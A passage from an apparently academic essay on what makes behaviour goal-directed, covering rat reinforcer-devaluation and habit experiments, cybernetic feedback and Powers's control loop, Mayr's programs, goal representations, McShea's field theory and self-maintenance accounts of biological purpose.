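Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct description of a system under certain assumptions. These include that every agent always maximises its expected utility, and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relationship she likes between a variable and the things that influence it. Neither assumption holds for a real mouse in a laboratory. The result also depends on which variables she includes. If she left the cheese out of her model, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as its goal, as if it liked the right-hand square for its own sake. If two agents share a goal, the procedure merges them into one. Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, wrote in the comments on an online post by zac_kenton that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts,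 and that it hardly matters whether anyone can run the algorithms in practice.

### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists had been running a practical version of this test for about forty years. Anthony Dickinson later stated the idea as two criteria, which Okasha discusses. Under the goal criterion, an action is goal-directed only if it is sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. Under the instrumental criterion, it must also be sensitive to the causal relationship between the action and the outcome. For the mouse, an experimenter could test the first criterion by spoiling the cheese and the second by changing the ice.

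Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the goal criterion in two experiments. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The foods came on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters often create such aversions with lithium chloride, which makes a rat feel ill after eating. Finally, both groups could press the lever but received no food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

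Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Later tests, in which pressing brought food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The main test had to be run without food, or the rats could have learned during it that pressing now produced something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was bad.

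On the older stimulus-response theory, they should not have been able to do this. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so the sight of the lever comes to trigger pressing. The link contains no information about which food followed, so a later aversion to the food should leave it as strong as before.

Some rats keep pressing a lever for food after they have acquired an aversion to it. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an experiment that Adams published in 1980. The rats had one session in which every press earned a sucrose pellet, then four half-hour sessions in which a press earned a pellet only after a varying interval, nominally 60 seconds. An aversion to the pellets did not detectably change how much the rats pressed when no food came. When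 pressing brought pellets again, the averse rats pressed less than the others, which showed that they had acquired the aversion. In 1982 Adams found that an aversion to the food reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Psychologists call the overtrained behaviour a habit. People have habits too. Nelson quotes a participant in a diary study who went to get the car out but stopped on the back porch to put on wellington boots and a gardening jacket.

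Overtraining does not reliably make pressing insensitive to the value of the food. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that pressing remained sensitive to it after extensive training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, tested the idea that goal-directed control gets stronger with practice. They used ratio schedules, in which the amount of food depends on the number of presses, whereas on an interval schedule like the one Adams used in 1980, pressing faster earns little extra food. Sensitivity to the food's value appeared to grow as training on the ratio schedules went on.

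Nelson's experiments suggest that predictability matters more than the amount of practice. His rats formed habits as their rate of pressing became stable. When he then changed the schedule or the size of the reward, they again appeared sensitive to the value of the food, despite their long training. Dickinson's related explanation is that an animal pressing at a high, constant rate no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press.

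Failing the test is also weaker evidence than passing it. A failure means only that the experimenter found no difference between two groups, and a small difference is easy to miss. A rat may also fail because it lacks relevant information. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), confirmed that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their pressing in a test without food, unless they have already eaten the pellets when less hungry. A rat without this experience may be pressing to get the pellets because it has not yet learned that they are less appealing when it is less hungry.

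Even so, these experiments can detect a difference that Lee and McShea's measures would miss. Two rats may press the same lever equally often and get the same number of pellets, while only one presses because of what the pellets are now worth to it.

### How quickly the behaviour has to adapt

Consequences can still affect a habitual rat's behaviour. Nelson describes omission schedules, on which food comes when the rat does not press, and pressing prevents or delays it. Under some conditions, rats on these schedules press far less. This could happen even if Thorndike was right about them, since the food would strengthen whatever they were doing instead of pressing. A mouse that learned only by stimulus and response could pass Kenton and colleagues' test in the same way, because the experimenter looks at its rule only after it has finished learning.

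Wright's conditions do not separate the two kinds of rat either, since a habit of pressing also exists because pressing brought food. The goal-directed rat is different because it changes its behaviour before any new behaviour has earned a reward.

A thermostat compensates for changes in the weather but not for a change in what its own action does. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat alone is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have produced a different policy in a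 different environment, but the policy generally won't change once training is over. They consider it an important insight that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that created it.

If creation processes count, though, it is hard to say which systems to exclude. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. Likewise, stags' antlers would have evolved differently if they had affected fights differently, so antlers together with their evolutionary history should pass too, even though antlers are not trying to achieve anything. The process of evolution would also seem to be an agent, whereas Okasha takes Darwinism to rule out any sense in which evolution is goal-directed. But if we count only what a system can learn in its own lifetime, we exclude the thermostat and probably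 the newt's iris, which can't learn a new way to make a lens.

Combining Wright's view with the systems view works better. We could require that the system itself varies what it does as conditions change, and that it has this capacity because such variation tended to lead to the goal. Thermostats and irises then qualify, but rocks and antlers do not, since they don't adjust to anything. The drawback is that "because" now covers learning, design and natural selection, which have little in common beyond favouring what works.

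### Whether the instrumental criterion asks too much

Dickinson argues that rats meet both of his criteria, but Okasha thinks the instrumental one is too strict. An animal that can learn how rewards depend on its actions can perhaps reason that if it did one thing, it would get another. The criterion was supposed to detect whether an animal acts on states that resemble beliefs and desires, and such reasoning goes beyond that.

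The piping plover is a possible example. When a predator approaches its young, the plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away, adjusting its display to where the predator is and how it moves. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argues that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. If somebody trained foxes to run straight to the nest whenever a plover feigned an injury, and the plover never learned to stop feigning, it would fail the instrumental criterion. But it might still want to protect its young and be unable to revise its belief about how to do it.

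It is hard to say what would distinguish an unchangeable belief of this kind from a reflex. Okasha suggests calling an animal's behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that it cannot feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits that this criterion is vaguer and generally takes experiments to apply, as with the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seems to survey the ground before setting off. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about which way to move, based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, although anyone watching would suspect that it was planning a route.

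Dickinson's criteria are therefore more useful as evidence of goal-directedness than as a definition of it. A rat that passes both tests is very probably pressing the lever to get food, but a plover that failed the instrumental test would show only that it can't learn a new way to protect its chicks.

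## Feedback, programs and inner representations of the goal

If two rats press a lever equally often but only one does it to get food, the difference must be inside them. Several scientists and philosophers have looked for an internal feature that all goal-directed systems share.

### Signals from the goal

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

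Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as aiming at a final condition in which the system reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully. Although people make clocks for a purpose, a clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands do not move towards a final condition.

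They also required the behaviour to be active, meaning that the system supplies the energy. This excludes the marble in the bowl, whose only energy came from whoever lifted it. But they classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy the bird uses remains outside it. A vulture gliding down to a carcass would therefore not count as purposeful either, which seems wrong.

In negative feedback, a system responds to the difference between its present state and its goal in ways that tend to reduce it. A torpedo that homes in on a ship's noise, for example, turns left when it picks up the noise to its left. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by such feedback, and pointed out that this behaviour is compatible with determinism.

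Feedback can also make a system miss its target. If the torpedo turns too far each time it corrects its course, it will swing more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the movements of patients with a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and spills the water. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

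They were less clear about whether every goal requires feedback. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for anything it sees during the strike to alter the movement. They called this purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal must direct it at some time. The frog sees the fly before it strikes, but a signal that only sets the aim beforehand does not correct errors, just as the outdoor thermometer in the example of Sommerhoff's directive correlation did not correct errors in the room's temperature. If the frog is trying to catch the fly, it can have a goal without feedback during the strike.

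### Powers's control loop

William T. Powers, a control engineer, thought psychologists had misread Wiener's diagrams by taking the arrow labelled "input" for a stimulus to the senses. In an engineered device, this input is the reference signal, such as the temperature someone sets on a thermostat. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that an organism's reference signals come from inside it and are what we ordinarily call its purposes. The organism varies its output to keep what it perceives close to the reference.

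A simple version of the loop has two equations:

*o* = *k*(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *o* + *d*

The output *o* is proportional to the gap between the reference *r* and the perception *p*, and *k* is how strongly the system reacts to the gap. The perception depends on both the output and a disturbance *d*. In a heated room, *p* could be the reading on an indoor thermometer, *d* the temperature outside, and *o* the number of degrees by which the heater keeps the room warmer than the air outside. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

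*p* = (*kr* + *d*)/(*k* + 1)

With *r* = 20 and *k* = 49, this is (980 + *d*)/50.

| Outside temperature (*d*) | Warming by the heater (*o*) | Thermometer reading (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| −10°C | 29.4 degrees | 19.4°C |
| 0°C | 19.6 degrees | 19.6°C |
| 5°C | 14.7 degrees | 19.7°C |

The heater produces half as much heat on the mildest day as on the coldest, but the temperature reading differs by only 0.3 degrees. The reading never quite reaches 20°C, because this kind of heater would produce no heat if there were no gap between the reading and the target. Powers ran experiments in which people used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen while a computer disturbed it. The equivalent of *k* was typically at least 30, so people cancelled about 97 per cent of the disturbance.

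This heater also compensates for the open window, which the heater with the outdoor thermometer could not do. If it is freezing outside and the window doubles the heat loss, each unit of heat warms the room half as much, which has the same effect as halving *k*. The room settles at about 19.2°C instead of cooling towards 10°C.

The equations describe where the loop settles, but it gets there only if the output changes gradually. Suppose it is 0°C inside and out, and the heater responds fully and immediately to each reading. The gap is 20, so the output jumps to 980. The gap is then −960, and the next output is −47,040. Powers avoided this in his calculations by letting the output move only a fraction of the way to its newly calculated value at each step. With *k* = 49, a fraction of 1/50 takes the output to the right value in one step. At 1/25 the output swings back and forth forever, and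 above that the swings grow, much like those of the patient's hand.

Powers insisted that such systems control what they sense. Suppose it is 0°C outside and a lamp next to the thermometer adds 5 degrees to its reading. The thermometer settles at 19.7°C, as it did on the mild day, but the room is now at 14.7°C. Engineers can shield a thermometer from lamps, but Powers thought that the consequences of an organism's actions can matter to it only if they affect its inputs. This seems too strong for people. A woman who makes a will wants her daughter to have the house, though she herself will not be alive to perceive it. Signing the will may reassure her, but if she wanted only reassurance, an invalid will that she believed was valid would do just as well.

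His warning to experimenters is more convincing. A bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns to follow a moving bug. The turn is precise because of the geometry of the situation, since only a matching turn keeps the bug's image still on the retina. When the bird follows the bug well, the image hardly moves, so there is very little stimulus to explain such a precise response. Similarly, if we double the heater's reaction by raising *k* to 98, it provides 29.7 degrees of warming on the coldest day instead of 29.4. Because two systems with quite different insides can show nearly the same pattern of compensation, someone who plotted the heating against the weather would learn very little about how the heater works.

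Powers applied the same analysis to animals that have to press a lever a fixed number of times for each food pellet. If a rat keeps its supply at two pellets a minute, it should press 20 times a minute when each pellet takes 10 presses and 40 times when each takes 20. With the 10-press requirement, one free pellet a minute should halve its pressing to 10 times a minute, and two should stop it. Powers said that experiments support this general pattern, except on extreme schedules, where the effort of pressing becomes a disturbance. But he did not try to explain learning, and it is hard to see how the analysis applies to rats that press from habit. A rat that has acquired an aversion to the pellets should have a reference of zero pellets a minute and stop pressing, yet some rats keep pressing.

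Yin has since argued in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. The equations alone do not show this, or even that the system contains a reference signal. In his general analysis, Powers defined the special value of the input as its value when nothing disturbs it, and a marble in a bowl has such a value, at the bottom, without any reference signal inside it. Better evidence for an internal reference comes from people who change it while everything outside them stays the same. For example, a navigator can hold the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north is west of true north.

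### Mayr's evolved program

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. It may keep a migrating bird on course, but something has to make the bird set off. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) held that a process is goal-directed if it owes its direction to a program. He defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. A program is material and exists before the process begins. The goal is coded in the program, so the goal does not have to act from the future.

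Some programs are closed, with complete instructions in the DNA. Others are open to experience, as when a gosling inherits a tendency to follow a parent but learns after hatching whom to follow. Mayr also recognised "somatic" programs, which are in the body rather than directly in the genes. One in a turkey's nervous system controls its courtship display. Rivers and falling stones reach an endpoint because of natural laws, without a program, so they have no goal.

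Nagel objected that the idea of open programs is obscure and that the program view counts too many things as goal-directed, including the knee-jerk reflex. Mayr replied that some reflexes do have goals, such as the eyelid closing when something threatens the eye, but that the knee jerk was probably an irrelevant property of certain nerves. If he was right, a response can be inborn and reliable without having a goal, so we need some way to tell which responses come from programs.

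Nagel also doubted that Mayr could separate programs from the workings of natural law. He argued that if radioactive decay is predictable, we could just as well say that uranium has a program for decaying. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels made a similar argument about a falling stone. Mayr answered that if the stone killed someone in the mountains, Engels would have to say that its program was to kill that person. This is a poor reply, since Engels would only have to say that the stone's program was to fall. Mayr's better reply was that all uranium decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique.

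His reason for excluding machines is less clear. He had once counted artefacts as goal-directed but later called them mere analogues. Yet he also said that the programs of biologists and information theorists are strictly equivalent, and that a program's origin is irrelevant to whether it counts as a program. On that definition, a guided missile with a program should have a goal.

Nagel's main objection is that nobody can see the program. Okasha pointed out that this is not a good reason to define goals by behaviour. It is still a problem for Mayr, because he admitted that biologists infer the program from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Unless they can also identify the program in some other way, saying that a salmon has a program for going home adds little to saying that it reliably goes home.

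Okasha rejects the program view for a different reason. Genes help to cause all the processes that Mayr had in mind, but the genome is highly reactive, and a gene's activity often depends on the conditions around it. The genome therefore does not fit well with the idea of a fixed set of instructions that starts the process. Allowing programs to be open does not help much, and Okasha concludes that the program is at best a metaphor. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects to both feedback and programs because they model organisms on artefacts and leave out the agent that has the goal.

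### States that resemble wanting

Woodfield began with people and argued that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve something. He thought we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that results from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

The heater's setting is a little like a want. It persists while the room is cold, it helps to cause the heating, and it has less and less effect as the room approaches 20°C. But unlike a person's wish for a warm room, it does not combine with beliefs. Someone who wants to be warm may fetch a jumper because she believes the heater is broken. Woodfield's account doesn't settle whether the heater is goal-directed unless he says how close the resemblance has to be.

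Nagel thought the account fails for tadpoles. The inner state that directs a tadpole's development into a frog would presumably be some complex part of its genetic material, and he saw no useful sense in which this resembles a belief or desire. Okasha agrees that a growing tadpole is not much like someone deliberately pursuing a goal. But he thinks Woodfield may still be right that biologists who attribute goals to other things are partly treating them as if they were human.

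### Searching for what does not exist

Lee and McShea describe how, in the late 1950s, the philosopher Israel Scheffler used searches for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone to argue against making negative feedback the central criterion of goal-directedness. If there is no Grail, a knight looking for it can't be correcting his course by signals from it. This problem of the missing goal-object also affects Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purpose, which requires a correlation with another object or event, because the knight would have no Grail to be correlated with.

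The salmon whose native stream has dried up is a slightly easier case for defenders of feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal only "at some time", and the salmon received signals from the stream when it hatched there. But if those old signals direct the salmon now, they must do so through some trace they left in it. A defender could add that the salmon also gets signals from the river it is swimming up. These may explain how it steers, but not why its goal is one dried-up stream rather than another.

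A goal representation solves the problem because it can exist when the goal does not. The knight has an idea of the Grail, and this idea helps to cause his search. It also explains how he differs from an alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone. The two men have different ideas of what they want to find, and feedback from the goal can't be the difference between them because neither gets any signal from what he is looking for.

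Powers's loop has a similar advantage, because its reference is inside the system. The heater would work towards 20°C even in a room that had never been that warm. But the loop needs a gap that narrows as the system gets closer, and the knight is no nearer to having the Grail in one country than in another. His idea of the Grail explains what he is looking for and why he has not stopped. To explain why he goes to one place first, we also need his beliefs about where it might be. Anyone who appeals to his idea must still explain how an inner state can stand for something that has never existed.

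### The inner state that goal-directed processes might share

Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have something important in common, the best candidate is a goal representation. He doubts that outward behaviour unites them, partly because people often show little persistence or plasticity. A man may start writing a novel, get stuck after a week and take up gardening. He was still pursuing a goal during that week, because he was acting on an idea of what he wanted to produce.

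The representation does not have to be conscious, since cognitive scientists often describe parts of an organism as representing things the organism is unaware of. A system might compare an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, and then change the actual state to match. Okasha says some, but not all, animal behaviour works this way. He prefers representations to Mayr's programs because scientists need the notion of representation anyway and it fits deliberate human action, where the representation happens to be conscious. Whether a system must have an inner model to succeed at its goals is a further question.

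This proposal also suggests how one inner state could lead to the same result by many routes. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that when we decide to drink from a glass, we choose the purpose and not the muscle contractions. The idea of having the glass at one's lips does not specify which hand lifts it or how far the elbow bends, so it can guide different movements.

The proposal is much harder to apply to embryos. For it to cover a tadpole, some state of the tadpole's genome would presumably have to represent the adult frog. Some philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent the traits they help to produce, but this is more controversial than saying that brain states represent things. Mayr's own view that each stage of development acts as a program for the next also gives some reason for doubt. If he was right, a tadpole could become a frog without containing anything that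 represents a frog, just as a row of dominoes can fall to the end without any domino representing the last one.

Dominoes don't correct mistakes, but Mayr noted that embryos constantly have to correct departures from normal development. This suggests that something in the embryo detects the error, but the detection could be quite local. Cells that respond to a gap beside them might close it without any state representing the whole animal. The best evidence for a goal representation would be a state that an experimenter could alter to make the embryo develop towards a different form and correct departures from that form instead. Turning the heater's dial changes its target temperature in much the same way. If embryos have no such state, Okasha would conclude that their development and our deliberate actions are not one natural kind, and that we may group them together only because both look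 to us like the pursuit of an end.

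## Direction from the surroundings or from self-maintenance

If nothing in a tadpole represents an adult frog, something else has to keep its development on course. In 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea proposed field theory, which holds that goal-directed things get their direction from a larger structure around them. Organisational theorists look instead at how living things maintain themselves, and hold that only self-maintaining systems can have goals of their own.

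### Field, entity and mechanism

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe goal-directed systems at three levels. The middle level is the entity with the goal, such as a sea turtle swimming to the beach where it hatched. The lower level consists of the mechanisms inside the entity, including its brain and muscles. The upper level is the field, a physical structure that contains the entity and can influence it wherever it goes. The turtle's field is the Earth's magnetic field. A turtle carried off course by a current is still inside the field and can use it to correct its heading, which accounts for the turtle's persistence. The field also surrounds the turtle wherever it starts, which accounts for its plasticity. Because the field is already present everywhere the turtle might wander, no future state has to cause its present behavior.

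The dung beetle's field is larger. After making a ball of dung, a beetle needs to get away from the pile without accidentally circling back, before another beetle steals the ball. In experiments by Marie Dacke and colleagues, beetles that could see the Milky Way moved away in straight lines, while beetles with small shields blocking their view of the sky became disoriented. The beetles steer by the sky, so someone who studied only their nerves and muscles would miss what guides them.

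Fields can also be inside an organism, as long as they are outside the part they guide. When cells in different regions of an embryo activate different genes, the products form chemical gradients, which biologists call morphogenetic fields. In sea urchins, a field that spans much of the embryo seems to guide skeleton-forming cells to their places. If a cell in a developing tissue drifts off course, the gradient around it can bring it back. A cell is part of the mechanism of its tissue, but it also acts as a field for the smaller structures inside it.

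In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) accept that genes produce the substances that make up these gradients, but deny that genes guide development. A gene sits inside a single cell and contains no map of the spine that the cell will belong to. If genes alone guided development, every cell would need advance instructions about when to move, where to go and what to become, and one error could ruin everything that followed. Similarly, engineers building a self-driving car without GPS or a road map would have to program every turn of the wheel for every possible trip. This is a good argument against genes guiding development alone, but Mayr had already allowed for programs that respond to what happens during development.

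A field directs an entity without fixing each step. A balloon's wall confines gas molecules but leaves them free to move anywhere inside it. An advertisement can increase bread sales across a town, although nobody can predict whether a particular reader will buy a loaf. Collisions and other influences from things of roughly the entity's own size, which Babcock and McShea call lateral causes, knock the entity off course, and the field tends to bring it back. One field can therefore guide many entities along different paths, or the same entity along different paths at different times.

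Fields are also a case of multiple realisation. Something counts as a field because of its relation to the things inside it, so fields can be as physically different as magnetism, light, sound, chemical gradients and swarms of insects. At their summer peak, the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic weigh about 96 million pounds in total, and they can take an estimated 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. Babcock and McShea speak of a "mosquito field" because the herd drifts towards places with fewer mosquitoes, much as a cell moves along a chemical gradient.

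Their notion of a field is so broad that they accept that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally, because it is so simple. Rain running down a bank into a lake also follows a field. They count evolution as goal-directed too, since ecological conditions guide whole lineages over many generations. They reply to the objection that their account is too broad by saying that the concept of a mechanism is just as broad. That is true, but calling something a mechanism does not imply that it is trying to reach a goal.

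### What the field leaves open

Two turtles from different beaches could meet in the middle of the ocean, in the same magnetic field, and swim off in different directions. The field helps each of them find its way, but the difference between their goals must be in the turtles. Similarly, a beetle can use the Milky Way to keep to a straight line, but it can't use it to tell which direction is away from a dung pile, because the Milky Way looks the same from both sides of the pile.

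Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, in which a genetic switch makes an organism move towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another. They say that this probably involves two goal-directed processes. The light directs the organism's movement, and if the switching is also goal-directed, a field inside the organism directs the switch. This may well be right, but it implies that the light does not determine whether the organism approaches or retreats. They also claim that the magnetic field is the turtle's only source of information about the way to its beach. This is true only if we leave out the information about which beach is its own.

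Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, make a related objection using the worm *C. elegans*, which lives on rotting food. The worm eats some of the bacteria there, but others make it ill. In field theory, the harmful bacteria direct the worm to avoid them. Hill and colleagues reply that the worm responds to a marker, a physical sign of what matters to it, in this case a smell. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, so worms approach them. Worms can then learn from experience to avoid the smell, so their response changes even though the bacteria have not.

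A field theorist could answer that the relevant field was always the smell. That makes it difficult to explain why the worm was mistaken to approach the harmful bacteria, since it followed that field perfectly well.

### García-Valdecasas's challenge

The philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas also thinks that field theory covers too much. *Living systems are targeted* (García-Valdecasas, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of process that move in one direction. Terminal processes follow the general tendency of energy to spread out, which physicists describe as an increase in entropy. Targeted processes use the same tendency to stay away from equilibrium. For example, a cup of tea cools to the temperature of the kitchen. A mouse in the kitchen also loses heat, but it burns food to replace that heat, and it cools to room temperature only if it dies.

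In his view, living things use terminal processes to hold off their own decay. They also produce their own sources of guidance, so they are targeted at themselves as well as at fields outside them. He thinks field theory as it stands cannot account for this, but he offers the distinction as a way to improve the theory.

On the point about guidance, Babcock and McShea had already allowed that an embryo's own cells produce the gradients that guide them. They insist only that a gradient is larger than the cells and outside them. They could also say that the tea and the mouse differ only in degree, since they hold that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that simple systems have little of it. This second answer is weaker, because getting cold is bad for the mouse but not for the tea, and making the tea more complicated would not change that.

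Staying away from equilibrium is not enough to explain the difference, though. A refrigerator uses energy to keep its inside colder than the kitchen, but it does not repair or replace its own worn parts, as the mouse does.

### Systems that maintain themselves

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base their account of goals on this kind of self-maintenance. They start from constraints, which limit or channel processes, as blood vessels channel blood. In a living body, the constraints depend on one another. The heart pumps blood through the vessels to the lungs and liver, and it would soon stop without them. This mutual dependence is called closure of constraints, and Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich made it the basis of biological teleology in 2017. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, the approach adopts Immanuel Kant's idea that organisms have a purpose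 of their own, but reinterprets it so that causes in the organism can produce that purpose. This requires accepting more than one kind of causation.

Closure provides a standard of success and failure. The rest of the body depends on the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate. If the heart pumps too slowly, other organs begin to fail, and eventually the heart does too. A weak heart is therefore doing its job badly, and we can say so without mentioning a designer or the evolutionary history of hearts. No such standard applies to the marble, because neither the marble nor the bowl needs the marble to reach the bottom to go on existing.

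García-Valdecasas (2021) objects to this account too. In autopoiesis, an influential version of it by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, a living system continually produces its own components. García-Valdecasas argues that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction makes products that speed up the same reaction, meets the defining conditions of autopoiesis but has no purpose. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) propose a more demanding model, in which self-organising chemical processes complement each other and together give rise to something like a purposeful disposition. They say the model is detailed enough to build. Building it would show that fairly simple chemistry can maintain itself in this way. It would not settle whether such chemistry has a goal, because critics of the organisational account doubt that self-maintenance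 is sufficient for having one.

### Goals that come and go

Keeping a heart beating is very different from buying a drink. Barandiaran and Rama try to connect the two by arguing that behaviour also maintains itself. Each repetition of a habit strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it, much as water deepens a river's bed and the deeper bed then channels more of the water. They think that a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but that a person's habits support one another and together form an identity. Maintaining this network of habits is the most general goal, and more specific goals contribute to it.

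They describe a specific goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points. But they point out that not every attractor can be a goal. If every state in which a system ends up were its goal, nothing could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also go away when we achieve them, whereas the marble's attractor is still at the bottom of the bowl after the marble arrives. They therefore treat goals as transient attractors, which shape behaviour for a time and then give way to others. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, where the ball's weight changes the slopes as it moves.

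These goals form a network of means and ends. In the main example, a man at a party wants to drink ginger ale from his favourite kind of glass. He needs both the drink and the glass, and he might find each in several places. He finds no ginger ale in the refrigerator or the pantry, so he tries a shop and then a café, which has some. He then starts looking for the glass. If the café had also had no ginger ale, he would have had to give up on it and find some other way to feel at home at the party.

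The example illustrates their conditions for goal-directed behaviour:

1. The behaviour starts because of the goal. If a man out for a walk happens to find a 50-euro note, finding it was not the goal of his walk.
2. The behaviour can change to suit the goal, either by small corrections or by a switch to another method.
3. The behaviour ends in a way that reflects the result. After succeeding, the agent moves on to something else. After failing, it tries again, tries another way or gives up and turns to a different goal.

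The third condition adds the most to plasticity and persistence. Someone who repeatedly checks a locked door without learning anything new is persistent, but Barandiaran and Rama do not count this as pursuing a goal. Repetition can be goal-directed if the goal requires it, as when someone applies several coats of paint.

They apply these conditions to a mistake that infants make at about eight to twelve months. An adult hides a toy in place A, and the infant finds it there. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. If the infant then has to wait a few seconds, it often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the more recent memory of seeing the toy go to B. They say the infant still has the goal of getting the toy. One piece of evidence is that infants look at other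 people more just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests they expected to find the toy there.

This is a reasonable account of the mistake, but self-maintenance plays almost no part in it. We can tell that the infant has failed because it wanted the toy and did not get it. Saying that one lost toy threatens the infant's identity would be far-fetched. The network of means and ends sets a standard of success for each smaller goal, whether or not the goal at the top is self-maintenance.

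### Whether goals need value

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau rejects several ways that defenders of the systems view might repair Nagel's orthogonality condition. One repair would require at least two independent forces that restore the system to its goal. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it is restored by both gravity and magnetism, but the magnet does not give it a goal. Another repair would require the two forces to be coordinated. This excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of the blood steady, because each responds to the blood and not to the other. Bedau attributes the flaws of the systems view to its attempt to describe goals without mentioning value.

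The value must be more than somebody's interest in the outcome. Bedau points out that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal, and that there are probably undiscovered organisms with goals that nobody cares about. The organisational account offers a more promising kind of value, because an outcome can be good for an organism by helping it continue to exist, whether or not anyone cares about it.

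Hill and colleagues also treat success and failure as central to goal-directedness. They argue that an action has to be reliable, accurate, timely and effective, and that markers make this possible. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach is full, hours before most of the nutrients have reached its tissues. If it waited for them, it would eat far too much. Blood platelets detect an injury indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a large protein that blood comes into contact with when a vessel is damaged. The same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery can start a clot when there is no injury, and the clot may block the artery. This clot is a mistake because the goal of clotting is to prevent life-threatening blood loss.

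Hill and colleagues give a similar answer to an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, so Nagel would apparently have to say that its goal is to destroy them. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents, but the system misidentifies the body's cells because they carry markers it cannot tell apart from those of an infection.

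This verdict is surely right, but they reach it by assuming that organisms have survival goals, such as fighting infection. Their account explains how a system can make a mistake given its goal, but not why the immune system has this goal rather than the one its behaviour suggests. An organisational theorist could answer that the body depends on the immune system to destroy infections, not healthy joints.

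### A torpedo, an embryo and a hunger striker

A homing torpedo is an easy case for field theory. Sound spreads out from the ship, so if a current drags the torpedo off course, it is still within the sound and can turn back. On the organisational account, the torpedo has no goal of its own, because none of its parts depends on its hitting the ship, and hitting the ship destroys it. The dispute is partly about words, since Barandiaran and Rama are willing to call such devices goal-directed but say that the goals come from designers or users and that the devices are not genuinely purposeful.

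The ship's crew might drop a decoy that makes the same noise as the ship. If the torpedo turns towards the decoy, it is following a sound field just as well as before. Field theory alone gives no reason to say that the decoy has fooled the torpedo, though we would naturally say so. An organisational theorist can say that the torpedo has failed by its designers' standards, though not by any standard of its own.

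An embryo is a harder case for both views. Gradients may explain how a cell finds its place, but the embryo makes the gradients itself, so the direction comes from within the embryo as a whole. Babcock and McShea answer that the ultimate guidance is external, because ecological conditions shaped the gradients through natural selection. But, as with the newt's eye, past selection explains why the embryo has such gradients without explaining what directs its cells today.

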